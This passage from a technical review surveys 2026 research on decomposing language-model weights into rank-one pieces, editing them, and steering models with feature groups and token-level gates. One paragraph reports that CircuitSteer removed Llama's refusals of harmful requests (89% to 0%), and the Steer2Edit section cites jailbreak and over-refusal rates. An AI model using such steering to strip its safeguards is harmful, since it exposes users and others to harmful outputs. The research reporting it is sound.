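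The methods differ too much for these results to contradict each other. ICA networks consist of raw entries of the hidden state, and sparse features may correspond better between models. Sun and colleagues also used an easier test, which checked only whether pairs with similar descriptions scored higher than random pairs. They still built a separate set of parcels for each model, and they do not report using one model's signature to detect or correct failures in another. Reusing parcels looks more promising among fine-tuned versions of a single model. A mathematics model trained from Llama 2 on hundreds of billions of additional tokens still scored 0.83 when compared with Llama 2's chat version, so parcels built for a base model might remain usable in models trained from it.

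## Editing pieces of a model's weights

Steering a parcel works only while it is switched on, but a change to the weights lasts. Making a precise change requires knowing what the parts of a weight matrix do. Bushnaq and colleagues, led from the interpretability company Goodfire, try to find out by splitting the matrices into thousands of simple pieces. Editing individual pieces has changed how a very small model completes emoticons and has destroyed its ability to handle German. Ordinary fine-tuning did better on the emoticons when it had enough examples, and an early test on larger models went badly. The team also argues that many published subnetworks leave out most of the parts a model uses.

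### A matrix as a sum of pieces

Each piece is a rank-one matrix with a read direction $v$ and a write direction $u$. Given an input $x$, it computes the activation $v \cdot x$ and outputs that multiple of $u$. The whole matrix is the sum of its pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad Wx \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot x)\,u_c$$

A piece works much like a feed-forward neuron without the nonlinearity, but any weight matrix can be split into pieces, including the matrices in attention layers. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns.

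A two-by-two matrix shows what removing a piece does:

$$\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left-hand piece, P, reads (1, 0) and writes (2, 0). The right-hand piece, Q, reads (0, 1) and writes (1, 1). The full matrix therefore turns the input (1, 0) into (2, 0) and the input (0, 1) into (1, 1). Removing Q leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged but reduces the output for (0, 1) to (0, 0), so of these two inputs, only the second depends on Q.

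The same matrix can be split in many other ways. For example, a piece that reads (1, 1) and writes (1.5, 0.5) and a piece that reads (1, −1) and writes (0.5, −0.5) also add up to it. With that split, the model needs both pieces to process either (1, 0) or (0, 1). If those are the only inputs it ever receives, P and Q are the better description, because each input needs only one piece.

### How training finds the pieces

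The earliest method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used components that were each as large as the whole model, and researchers had to guess how many an input would need. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used rank-one components instead and tested them by random ablation. They ran these tests only on toy networks whose mechanisms were already known. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended the method to small transformers and recovered the expected two-step circuit for copying a repeated sequence. The 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds deliberately harmful ablations.

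VPD trains a second network alongside the pieces. This importance network takes the inputs to all the matrices and gives every piece, at every token, an importance $g$ between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 has to stay. It should be possible to remove a piece with importance 0, fully or partly and in any combination with other unimportant pieces, without changing the output. Training checks this by multiplying each piece by a mask

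$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c$$

where $r_c$ can be anything from 0 to 1. If $g_c$ is 1, the mask is always 1. The objective is a weighted sum of five penalties.

| Part of the objective | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Random ablation | Changes in the model's output when the $r$ values are random |
| Adversarial ablation | Changes in the output when an optimiser chooses the $r$ values to do as much damage as possible |
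| Importance | Any importance above zero, through the sum of $g^p$ |
| Frequency | Pieces that matter at many tokens, through $s \log_2(1+s)$, where $s$ is the piece's total $g^p$ over a batch |
| Remainder | The squared difference between the original matrix and the sum of its pieces |

The frequency penalty discourages pieces that do two unrelated jobs. A piece that matters at 8 tokens has a penalty of 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4. Splitting it into two pieces that matter at 4 tokens each lowers the total penalty to 18.6.

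The ablation penalties rule out pieces that only look removable. Suppose the toy matrix also had two pieces that read (1, 0): R, which writes (0, 5), and S, which writes (0, −5). They cancel, so removing both doesn't change the output for any input. They would therefore pass a test that removes all the supposedly unimportant pieces at once. But removing S alone changes the output for (1, 0) from (2, 0) to (2, 5). Random masks can miss combinations like this when there are thousands of pieces, so VPD searches for harmful ones, taking three optimisation steps towards greater damage for every training step.

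### Ten thousand pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, which they had trained on part of the Pile, a large public text collection. They split all 24 of its attention and feed-forward matrices into pieces, but not the matrices that convert tokens to and from hidden states. Of the 38,912 pieces available in training, 9,972 ended up in use, and about 205 of those matter at a typical token. The number in use hardly changed when they varied the number available from half to four times the original. By contrast, transcoders given more features used nearly all of them, often by dividing a broad feature into narrower ones.

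Many of the pieces respond to recognisable kinds of text, such as opening brackets or forms of "to be". Pieces in attention layers usually span several heads. One pair makes several heads in the same layer attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's query half weakened that attention. A search that treats each head as a unit would split this mechanism across several heads.

The simplification makes the model's predictions less accurate. The original model's prediction error (cross-entropy loss) is 2.71, and with all the pieces switched on it is 2.72. Keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raises it to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

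The pieces also vary between training runs. Bushnaq and colleagues matched each piece in one run with the most similar piece in another. The average cosine similarity was 0.48 for write directions and 0.52 for read directions, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. As with the H-neurons, a given piece may therefore be one of several that would have worked as well. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally valid decompositions, and they give more weight to whether the pieces survive ablation.

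### A subnetwork for one pronoun

In "The princess lost her crown", the small model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". Bushnaq and colleagues kept the decomposition fixed and searched for the smallest set of pieces that still made "her" likely, even when an optimiser chose harmful masks for the rest. Their search left 150 pieces.

An attribution graph of these pieces has two main pathways. In one, the earliest feed-forward block responds to "princess", and attention in the last layer carries something like "female" forward to "lost". Removing the last attention piece on this pathway from the full model makes "his" the most likely next word. The other pathway responds to the verb "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns that could follow it.

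The search returned 160 pieces for "The prince lost his crown", 95 of which it also returned for the princess example. The shared pieces include the verb pathway but not the pathway that carries "female".

Bushnaq and colleagues then repeated the princess search without harmful or random masks, removing whatever the search marked as unimportant. Only six pieces remained, nearly all among the strongest in the same two pathways. The table shows the probability of "her" with each set, depending on what happens to the other pieces.

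| Pieces kept | Others removed | Others scaled at random | Others scaled to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

### Do subnetworks need an adversarial test?

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude from results like these that the six-piece subnetwork does not faithfully describe how the model predicts "her". The six pieces are enough to produce the word, but they do not suppress other pathways that favour different words. Searching with random masks did not help much, since it kept 14 pieces and the probability of "her" still fell below 0.0005 under harmful masks. The researchers believe the same problem affects much of the published work on subnetworks, because most of it looks for parts that suffice when everything else is removed.

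They also give a more general reason for the stricter test. Without it, a decomposition could have a separate piece for every training text, built to reproduce the model's output on that text and treated as unimportant everywhere else. The output would always be perfect with only the important piece switched on, but the decomposition would be a lookup table from which we learn nothing about the model. Requiring unimportant pieces to be harmless in any combination rules this out.

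The most persuasive evidence comes from another example, in which only the adversarial test agrees with an ordinary ablation of the full model. The model has to close the bracket in "< u , v >". Removing a handful of attention pieces in the second layer from the full model cut the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so the model clearly relies on them. Removing them from the subnetwork had almost the same effect in the adversarial test, which uses harmful masks, and left a probability of 0.021. In the simpler test, which turns off all the unimportant pieces, the probability stayed at about 1.000 after the same removal.

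This is a good reason to distrust any claim that a small subnetwork is all a model uses. The objection applies to the experiment in which GPT-2 kept its accuracy with only its ICA networks switched on, because that experiment tested only one combination of removals. It applies less to the H-neurons, since they were never meant to reproduce the model's answers on their own.

An incomplete subnetwork can still be useful for steering. The six pieces found for the princess prompt also produce "her" in "The lady lost her crown". When the princess prompt runs on the six pieces found for the prince instead, the model predicts "his". These pieces are therefore the right place to start changing the pronoun. The missing pieces matter more for monitoring every route to a behaviour or checking that an edit has blocked them all.

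The small subnetworks often predict the right word more confidently than the full model does, which the team counts against them. This argument is weaker than it looks, because the 150-piece subnetwork does the same, with a probability of 1.000 compared with the model's 0.586. Both searches reward a high probability of "her", so overconfidence is expected with or without an adversary.

The adversarial test can also be too strict. Suppose 100 pieces that the model isn't using each add a little noise to some score, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. With all of them on, the noise cancels. With random masks, the total is typically about 0.3 in either direction. But an optimiser can keep the 50 positive pieces and remove the 50 negative ones, for a total of 5. To limit this, Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate the whole decomposition with one set of harmful masks shared by all the texts in a batch,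 so that the optimiser can't exploit the noise in each text separately. A search on a single prompt seems to have no such protection, so some of the 150 pieces may be kept only because the optimiser could otherwise exploit noise in this way.

Even with shared masks, the decomposition fails if the attack is optimised for long enough. The team measured how far the masked model's next-token probabilities diverged from the original's, with 0 meaning no difference. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 optimisation steps, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. They say they have no satisfactory answer to how much robustness is enough, and suggest testing the kinds of ablation people might realistically want to make. That is sensible, but it makes faithfulness a matter of degree, and the number of pieces in a subnetwork then depends partly on how hard the researcher attacks it.

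### Rewriting the emoticon piece

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether they could edit a piece by making the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". Simply making "o" more likely after every colon would not do, because most colons have nothing to do with emoticons. In the third layer's feed-forward block, they found six pieces that respond to the eyes of an emoticon and hardly at all to the same characters elsewhere. They chose one and replaced its write direction:

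$$u \to -\alpha\,\frac{e_o}{\|e_o\|}$$

Here $e_o$ is the direction in the hidden state that raises the score of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The minus sign cancels the negative sign of this piece's activation on emoticon eyes. The edit requires no training.

The toy matrix shows why such an edit is appealing and where its off-target effects come from. Changing Q's write direction from (1, 1) to (0, 3) changes the output for (0, 1) to (0, 3) and leaves the output for (1, 0) at (2, 0). But it also changes the output for (1, 0.2), which activates Q only weakly, from (2.2, 0.2) to (2, 0.6). The edited model doesn't use the importance network, so nothing switches Q off on inputs where it is supposed to be unimportant. Like the rank-one edits that Wang and Veitch analysed, this edit adds its new direction in proportion to Q's activation, however small.

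For comparison, the team trained the same matrix with LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and learns a small low-rank addition. The training rewarded "o" after emoticon eyes and penalised any change in the model's predictions for the 20 tokens on either side. With only 10 examples, LoRA had smaller off-target effects than the manual edit on tokens near an emoticon, but larger ones in the rest of the dataset. With 947 examples, LoRA's off-target effects were smaller in both places. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* describes the manual edit's off-target effects as similarly low but acknowledges a performance gap.

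The decomposition supplied LoRA's training examples, which were the places where the emoticon piece mattered. Without it, someone would have had to find 947 emoticons another way, though that isn't hard. Success was also measured only on tokens where the chosen piece is active, so the results don't show whether the edit misses emoticons handled by the other five pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they picked this task because the model had pieces devoted to it, and that the edit was the first technique they tried. The experiment is fair evidence that rewriting a piece has roughly the effect its description suggests, but it is not evidence that most behaviours have a piece devoted to them.

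### Rescaling the German piece

Later in 2026, a Goodfire researcher made an even smaller change to the same model, multiplying one existing piece by a single number:

$$W \to W + (\alpha - 1)\,u v^\top$$

The aim was to destroy the model's ability to predict German while preserving its English. Success meant raising the loss on German to about 10.8, the loss of a model that assigns every token equal probability, while raising the loss on English by less than 0.1.

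The experiment trained one multiplier for each of 16 pieces connected with German. When there were few German tokens to learn from, this damaged English less than LoRA did, but LoRA overtook it as the amount of German grew. Both methods also often ruined the model's French, Spanish and Italian, partly because the training penalised only damage to English when it should have penalised damage to everything except German.

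The pieces' labels suggested an explanation, since most of the 16 referred to foreign languages in general and only one, for a piece in the last layer's attention, referred to German alone. The researcher therefore dropped the other 15 pieces and trained a single multiplier for the remaining one. The best multiplier was negative, so the piece suppressed German instead of promoting it.

| Method | Numbers trained | German tokens needed | French and Spanish | Italian |
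|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the German piece | 1 | About 4 | Almost untouched | Damaged |
| Rank-one LoRA on that piece's matrix | 1,536 | More than 4, fewer than 32 | Damaged | Damaged |
| Rank-one LoRA on all 24 matrices | About 55,000 | 32 | Often badly damaged | Often badly damaged |

Restricting LoRA training to the same matrix was not enough to protect French and Spanish, so the piece's own directions must matter, not just its location. The experiment did not compare this edit with rescaling other pieces or steering along a sparse feature for German, so it is unclear whether this precision is special to weight pieces.

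Italian suffered because the piece also responds to Italian, as a closer look at the texts that activate it showed. The label omitted this. A language model had written the labels from at most 30 examples per piece, so such omissions are likely. An operator who trusted the label would have correctly predicted the effects on French and Spanish but not on Italian.

The researcher acknowledges that the saving in German text is less impressive than it sounds, because the decomposition and the labels had already used German. Needing 4 German tokens instead of 32 saves about a sentence, while training the decomposition took about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 texts with 512 tokens each). That training would be easier to justify if one decomposition served for many edits.

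The protection of French and Spanish is more interesting because nobody asked for it. LoRA would probably have spared them too if its training data had included text in those languages. But operators can't list everything an edit should leave alone. An edit that can only amplify, weaken or reverse one existing piece of the model has fewer ways to cause unintended changes, though it also can't teach the model anything new.

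### Larger models

Both edits concern patterns that are easy to recognise in text. Nobody has yet used VPD to correct invented facts, sycophancy or faulty reasoning, and the edited model, which has 67 million parameters and struggles to write coherently, is too weak to be a good test of such corrections. Models that people use for tasks where these faults matter are at least a hundred times larger.

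Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tried VPD on one matrix from each of three bigger models and compared it with their own method. To test whether the pieces were interpretable, they showed a language model four texts that activate a piece and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. To test editing, they chose sparse features at the matrix's output, removed the pieces that seemed to affect them most, and measured how much the chosen features changed relative to all the others. The table gives this relative change as a multiple of the relative change from removing random pieces.

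| Model | Odd one out, VPD | Odd one out, Cao and colleagues' method | Editing precision against random, VPD | Editing precision against random, Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% | 0.9 | 6.7 |

In the two larger models, VPD's pieces were no easier to interpret than expected by chance, and in all three models, removing the chosen pieces was no more precise than removing random ones. VPD may have been poorly tuned. Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the importance penalty is among the most sensitive settings and usually needs adjusting for each model. Cao and colleagues used the same value for all three, though they also tried a version that adjusts the penalty automatically and reached the same conclusions.

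Their own method ties each piece to a sparse feature of the hidden state and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the matrix they belong to. VPD evaluates pieces by the model's final output, which in a deep network is many layers away. This difference may explain why the newer method scales better, although a test based on sparse features also favours pieces trained to match them. The newer method leaves out adversarial ablation, which had mixed effects in their experiments. They do not report how their pieces perform under harmful masks, so they leave the argument about faithfulness unanswered. The editing test measured only features next to the edited matrix, not the text the models produce.

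The computation required is another obstacle. Judging by its published dimensions, the importance network has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the 67-million-parameter model it describes. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance network, and deeper ones may also need more adversarial steps. The network also reads each text in both directions, so the importance it assigns at one token can depend on later words. It would have to be retrained to work without those later words before anyone could use it to forecast what a model is about to write.

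## Steering groups of features across layers, and gating them token by token

During 2026, several teams also tried to make steering more precise. Some chose the units to change more carefully, usually picking a group of sparse features across several layers. Others added a gate, which is a rule for which units to change or at which tokens. Groups of features work very well for swapping simple facts, but there is mixed evidence that they correct toxicity or sycophancy better than simpler steering does. Gates have shown a clearer benefit so far, mainly because they interfere less with harmless text.

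### Features that fire together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) use only a handful of prompts to find the parts of Gemma 2 2B that carry a country, or a relation such as "capital of". Each prompt gives three examples, such as the capital of Peru, and ends with "The capital city of China is". In every layer, they keep the sparse features that rank among the five most active at any token. They link two features in neighbouring layers if their activations along the prompt have a correlation above 0.9. For example, activations of 0, 0, 4, 1 in one layer and 0, 0, 8, 2 in the next have a correlation of 1.

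They then drop features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text. The remaining features separate into clusters, called components. They set each component to zero in turn and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Usually only two or three components have much effect. The main China component was identical for prompts about China's capital and its currency.

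Setting the China component to zero cut the probability of "Beijing" from 97% to almost nothing. The top candidates became Madrid, Warsaw, Rome and Paris, which are still capitals but not China's. When the capital component was set to zero instead, the top candidates were "the", "China" and "Beijing", each with a probability below 13%.

To replace China with Nigeria, Deng and colleagues set China's features to zero and raised Nigeria's by a tenth of their highest recorded activation. They tested this on differently worded questions. Asked for the capital of China, the model answered "Abuja" with 87% probability, and asked for China's language, it answered "English" with 71%. When they swapped the relation instead of the country, the model answered the language question with "Beijing". Swapping both at once made the model answer a question about China's currency with the capital of Nigeria.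 The table shows how often each kind of swap gave the predicted answer.

| Task | Swap the country or word | Swap the relation | Swap both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Translation of 11 words into three languages | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Transformations of 8 verbs (past tense, synonym and so on) | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The method's headline success rate of 98% comes from changing the target language of a translation. The method failed every time it was used to switch a verb question to synonyms, antonyms or the past tense.

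Steering groups of features works better than steering single features, but not by much. When Deng and colleagues used only the most influential feature for each country and relation, the three kinds of swap in the first row succeeded 83%, 83% and 75% of the time. Steering strength matters more. Country swaps succeeded 96% of the time at a tenth of the highest activation, 54% at a fifth and 22% at a quarter. The team picked the best strength using the same success rates it reports, so the rates might be somewhat lower for a new set of countries.

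A component may also be less of a mechanism than it looks. Two features that are active only on the same single token have a correlation of exactly 1, whatever they do there, so in a prompt of a few dozen tokens the method could partly be collecting every feature that responds to the word "China". Such a collection would still be useful for steering, but it may be incomplete. When the team replaced "fish" with other words in translation questions, the model often produced words for the sea, a river or a boat, so some information about fish remained outside the component.

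The side effects depend on the task. Removing country components left accuracy on unrelated country facts at 100% but lowered translation accuracy to 93%. Removing verb components lowered accuracy on country facts to 73%. A person also had to choose and sometimes combine the components, because the automatic labels were unreliable (none of the labels for Spain's features mentioned Spain).

Countries are a favourable case because their names appear in the prompt and each question has a definite answer. Flattery is harder because no single word in a prompt shows that the model is about to flatter the user.

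### Aligned features in several layers

*CircuitSteer* (Saadatinia, Razmara and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to toxicity, anger and sycophancy. It uses sparse features from four layers of Gemma-2-2B and five of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It links a feature to one in the next selected layer if both are active on the same text and their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1. Each link's score is the share of unwanted texts in which it appears minus the share of contrasting texts in which it appears. For example, a link that appears in 40 of 100 toxic prompts and 10 of 100 harmless ones scores 0.3. The method keeps the 30 highest-scoring links.

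The condition on direction is meant to stop the layers from working against each other. If one layer adds (1, 0) to the hidden state and a later one adds (−1, 0), the second cancels the first. A cosine of 0.1 is a loose requirement because it allows an angle of 84 degrees, which is nearly perpendicular. It would still exclude most random directions in a space of this size, but "aligned" overstates how similar the directions have to be.

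At each chosen layer $\ell$, the method averages the directions $d_i$ of the linked features $F_\ell$ and adds the result to the hidden state:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{|F_\ell|}\sum_{i \in F_\ell} d_i, \qquad h_\ell \to h_\ell + \lambda v_\ell$$

All layers share one coefficient $\lambda$, which is negative when the aim is to suppress a behaviour. As with the parcels, the added term is constant whatever the text.

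The table compares this with an ordinary steering vector at one layer. Each entry gives the drop in the unwanted behaviour's score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then the perplexity divided by the unsteered model's. Saadatinia and colleagues accept perplexity ratios between 0.01 and 1.5 and ignore drops below 0.02. "None" means no steering strength met both conditions.

| Behaviour | Gemma, one layer | Gemma, CircuitSteer | Llama, one layer | CircuitSteer, Llama |
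|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, web prompts | 0.022 (1.02) | 0.113 (1.32) | 0.090 (0.58) | 0.128 (0.51) |
| Toxicity, online comments | None | 0.072 (0.93) | 0.034 (0.57) | 0.034 (0.60) |
| Anger | 0.046 (0.92) | 0.135 (0.86) | 0.023 (0.94) | 0.091 (0.79) |
| Sycophancy | None | 0.057 (1.04) | None | 0.156 (1.37) |

CircuitSteer was the only one of nine methods to meet the conditions in all eight cases, but it produced the largest drop in only three. Inference-time intervention (ITI), which steers attention heads chosen with probes, lowered Llama's sycophancy score by 0.356, more than twice as much as CircuitSteer did, while multiplying perplexity by 1.03. CircuitSteer's effect on online comments in Llama was too small to distinguish from zero.

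The experiments that remove parts of the method support it less strongly than the paper suggests. For sycophancy in Gemma, only the full version kept the text fluent. In the other three tests, a simpler version matched or beat it. Dropping the direction condition gave a larger drop in Gemma's toxicity (0.088 against 0.075) with slightly lower perplexity. Restricting the method to one layer gave a larger drop in Llama's sycophancy (0.193 against 0.128), with a perplexity multiple of 1.04 instead of 1.49. For Llama's toxicity, the one-layer and full versions tied, both with a perplexity multiple of 0.12. Text that predictable may well be repetitive. Saadatinia and colleagues treat values near zero as a sign of collapse, though their cut-off is far lower than 0.12.

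Much of the benefit may come from steering at more layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, at the greatest strength tested, a one-layer vector lowered toxicity by 0.209, ordinary vectors at several layers lowered it by 0.417, and CircuitSteer lowered it by 0.451. On Gemma, ordinary vectors at CircuitSteer's own layers achieved twice its best drop in toxicity, but they kept the text fluent at only two of seven strengths, while CircuitSteer kept it fluent at all seven. That makes CircuitSteer easier to tune, though this may partly be because its vectors are shorter at the same coefficient. For instance, the average of nine perpendicular vectors of length 1 has a length of only 1/3.

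The method can also remove a safeguard. In Llama, it cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 89% to 0%, while the rate was 92% with a one-layer vector at the same coefficient. For this test, Saadatinia and colleagues read the features at the first output token, where a model usually commits to refusing or complying. The one-layer vector came from activations on the prompts, so the two methods differed in more than their number of layers. Median perplexity rose 2.7-fold, from 13.4 to 35.7, which would have exceeded the limit in the main experiments.

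### From a steering vector to chosen heads and neurons

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, a different team from the one behind the parcels, use a steering vector to decide which heads and neurons to edit permanently. For a head's output matrix or a neuron's output direction $W_i$, they first measure how closely its average output points along the steering vector $v$:

$$g_i = \cos(v,\, W_i\mu_i)$$

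where $\mu_i$ is the component's average input. The edit then has the form

$$\Delta W_i = \lambda_i \hat v \hat k_i^\top, \qquad \lambda_i = \mathrm{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\alpha,\, 0)}{\rho(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\hat v$ is $v$ scaled to length 1, and $\hat k_i$ is $W_i^\top v$ scaled the same way. The settings $\rho$ and $\alpha$ control the size and sparsity of the edits. Components with a small $g_i$ stay unchanged.

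Suppose $\hat v$ is (1, 0), $\rho$ is 0.5 and $\alpha$ is 0.8, so only components with $|g_i|$ above 0.4 change. A neuron with output direction (3, 4) and a positive average activation has $g_i = 0.6$. Its $\lambda_i$ is (0.6 − 0.4)/0.1 = 2, and its new output direction is (5, 4). If a neuron's output direction is (−3, 4), which works against the desired behaviour, its new output direction is (−1, 4).

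Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on unrelated tasks, these edits beat the best steering method by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the reasoning. The configurations they selected still had drawbacks. In the table, safety is the share of jailbreak prompts (harmful requests disguised to get around safety training) that the model refuses, truthfulness is accuracy on TruthfulQA, and the last column is average accuracy on mathematics, programming and common-sense questions.

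| Model | Aim | Target score, before and after | Unrelated tasks, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety | 49.9% → 88.2% | 35.5% → 28.0% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Safety | 66.6% → 97.0% | 51.8% → 35.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Safety | 73.9% → 98.2% | 76.6% → 76.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Truthfulness | 40.3% → 53.1% | 65.8% → 62.7% |

The Qwen result shows that a large gain can come with almost no loss on unrelated tasks, but the 70-billion-parameter Llama lost nearly a third of its performance on them. Shortening the reasoning also appears to lower accuracy on hard questions. Unedited, Qwen3-4B-Thinking used 6,675 tokens per problem on the MATH-500 set. With the standard edit, it used 4,136 and scored 44.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. With a variant that barely shortened the reasoning, it used 6,389 tokens on MATH-500 and scored 67.5% on GPQA.

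Unlike the work on parcels, this paper tests whether the safety gains come from refusing everything. Llama-2-7B-Chat already refused 60.1% of a set of harmless questions that sound risky, and the edit raised that to 66.4%. An ordinary steering vector caused about as many unnecessary refusals (65.8%) but stopped only 60.5% of the jailbreaks, while the edit stopped 88.1%. This is good evidence that the edit is more selective than the steering vector, although the starting model was already poor at telling harmless questions from harmful ones.

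The safety edits fell mostly on a few attention heads in later layers, while shorter reasoning required small changes to many neurons. Sun and colleagues conclude that these heads and neurons govern the respective behaviours. To support that, they would need a comparison with equally well-tuned edits at random heads, which they do not report. *REAL*, a 2026 method for choosing heads or layers, has the same problem. It trains a small autoencoder on each candidate's activations and favours the candidates whose codes best separate good responses from bad ones. It improved truthfulness by an average of 20% relative to ITI. But Wang and Veitch found that the heads that best separate true answers from false ones aren't necessarily the best ones to change.

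### Choosing entries of the hidden state at every token

Even a well-chosen steering vector does harm if it acts when nothing is wrong. Steer2Edit's changes adjust their own dose to some extent, as rank-one edits do, but a gate makes the decision explicit. The simplest kind computes a number $q(h)$ between 0 and 1 at every token and uses it to scale the vector:

$$h \to h + \alpha\, q(h)\, v$$

A method called CAST sets $q$ to 1 if the hidden state points far enough along a chosen direction and to 0 otherwise. DSAS uses the output of a probe for $q$, so it steers more strongly when the signs of unwanted behavior are stronger. When they steer, both methods change every entry of the hidden state.

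Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, add two gates that choose among the entries. (They call each entry a neuron, but it is one number in the hidden state, not a feed-forward neuron.) The first gate is fixed in advance. It measures how well each entry separates wanted from unwanted text and keeps the entry only if its AUROC is far enough from 0.5. The limit is seven times the variation expected by chance:

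$$\left|\mathrm{AUROC}_d - \tfrac12\right| > 7\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_2+1}{12\,n_1 n_2}}$$

With 700 examples of each kind, the square root is 0.0154, so entries with an AUROC between about 0.39 and 0.61 do not qualify. An entry can qualify with an AUROC above or below that range, since low activations may be as informative as high ones.

The second gate acts at every token. It models the entry's values on wanted and unwanted text as two Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions and asks which makes the current value more likely. Suppose an entry averages 2 on toxic text and 0 on harmless text, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. Its AUROC is 0.92, so it passes the fixed gate, and its part of the steering vector is 0 − 2 = −2. If its current value is 1.5, the two likelihoods are

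$$p(1.5 \mid \text{toxic}) = \frac{e^{-(1.5-2)^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = 0.352, \qquad p(1.5 \mid \text{harmless}) = \frac{e^{-1.5^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}} = 0.130$$

The method treats the two kinds of text as equally common, so the probability of "toxic" is 0.352/(0.352 + 0.130) = 0.73. This is above one half, so the gate opens and, with $\alpha = 0.5$ and $q = 1$, the entry moves from 1.5 to 0.5. If the entry had been 0.6, the probability would have been 0.31 and the entry would not have changed, even if the rest of the hidden state needed correction.

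Fereidouni and colleagues compared the gates by choosing, for each method, the strength that gave the least toxicity without raising perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by more than 5% or lowering a measure of general knowledge by more than 3%. The table gives the share of toxic continuations, with Wikipedia perplexity in brackets.

| Method | Gemma-3 4B | Qwen-3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 6.52% (16.06) | 6.42% (13.43) |
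| DSAS | 3.52% (15.76) | 4.06% (13.80) |
| DSAS with the fixed gate | 2.06% (16.34) | 3.18% (14.01) |
| DSAS with the token-by-token gate | 1.26% (15.29) | 1.86% (14.08) |
| DSAS with both (GAPS) | 0.48% (16.54) | 2.32% (14.07) |

Most of the improvement comes from the token-by-token gate, which in Qwen did better alone than with the fixed gate. What an entry is carrying at the current token is evidently more useful to know than whether it can carry a behaviour at all. A cruder gate that opened whenever a value was in the typical range for unwanted text did worse than the Gaussian comparison in all eight combinations of model, method and task. Many values in that range are just as normal on harmless text.

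Gains were smaller when the aim was to stop the model from mentioning a subject, such as babies or balloons. In Gemma, DSAS left 68% of the original mentions and GAPS left 53%. In Qwen, DSAS left 66% and GAPS left 59%.

The perplexity figures measure how steering affects the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text, not the quality of its steered continuations of toxic prompts. If the gate stayed closed on Wikipedia text but opened after an insult and made the model produce nonsense, the method would still score well on both perplexity and toxicity.

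### Spending the same budget on different tokens

Methods that steer different numbers of tokens are hard to compare, because one may be gentler simply by steering fewer of them. *Right Token, Right Time* (Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues, 2026) therefore has every gate steer the same average share of tokens. Every gate also adds the same vector, built from sparse features, at the same strength, so the gates differ only in which tokens they steer.

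The simplest competing gate steers each token at random with a fixed probability. Another steers where the model is most uncertain about the next token. Contrastive Feature Projection (CFP), one of the team's own gates, measures how far the hidden state already points in the desired direction and steers the tokens that score lowest. It requires only one extra dot product per token, but it scores each token in isolation.

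Their other gate, Closed-Loop Adaptive Bernoulli Steering (CLABS), also keeps a running average of recent errors. If $e_t$ is how far token $t$ falls short of the target, then

$$\bar e_t = (1-\beta)\bar e_{t-1} + \beta e_t, \qquad P(\text{steer}) = p_0 + \kappa_1 e_t + \kappa_2 \bar e_t$$

with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1. Take $\beta = 0.25$, $p_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa_1 = 0.1$ and $\kappa_2 = 0.3$. If three tokens are on target and the fourth falls short by 2, the running average is 0.5 and the chance of steering is 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.55. If all four fall short by 2, the running average is 1.37 and the chance is 0.81. CFP would treat the fourth token identically in both cases.

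On two base models and three target behaviours, CFP and CLABS changed the output more than the other gates at every matched budget. Their lead was largest when few tokens could be steered, and CLABS had a stronger effect than CFP in that setting. They also preserved fluency and variety best. When the goal was to reduce toxicity, they were the only gates whose outputs both automatic judges preferred to the unsteered model's for following instructions, at every budget. Because the gates intervened equally often at each budget, these differences must come from when they intervened.

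Eshraghi and colleagues also prove that CLABS settles down instead of swinging back and forth, provided that its settings lie within a certain range and that steering has a simple linear effect:

$$s_{t+1} = \varphi s_t + (1-\varphi)s_0 + c\,m_t + \text{noise}$$

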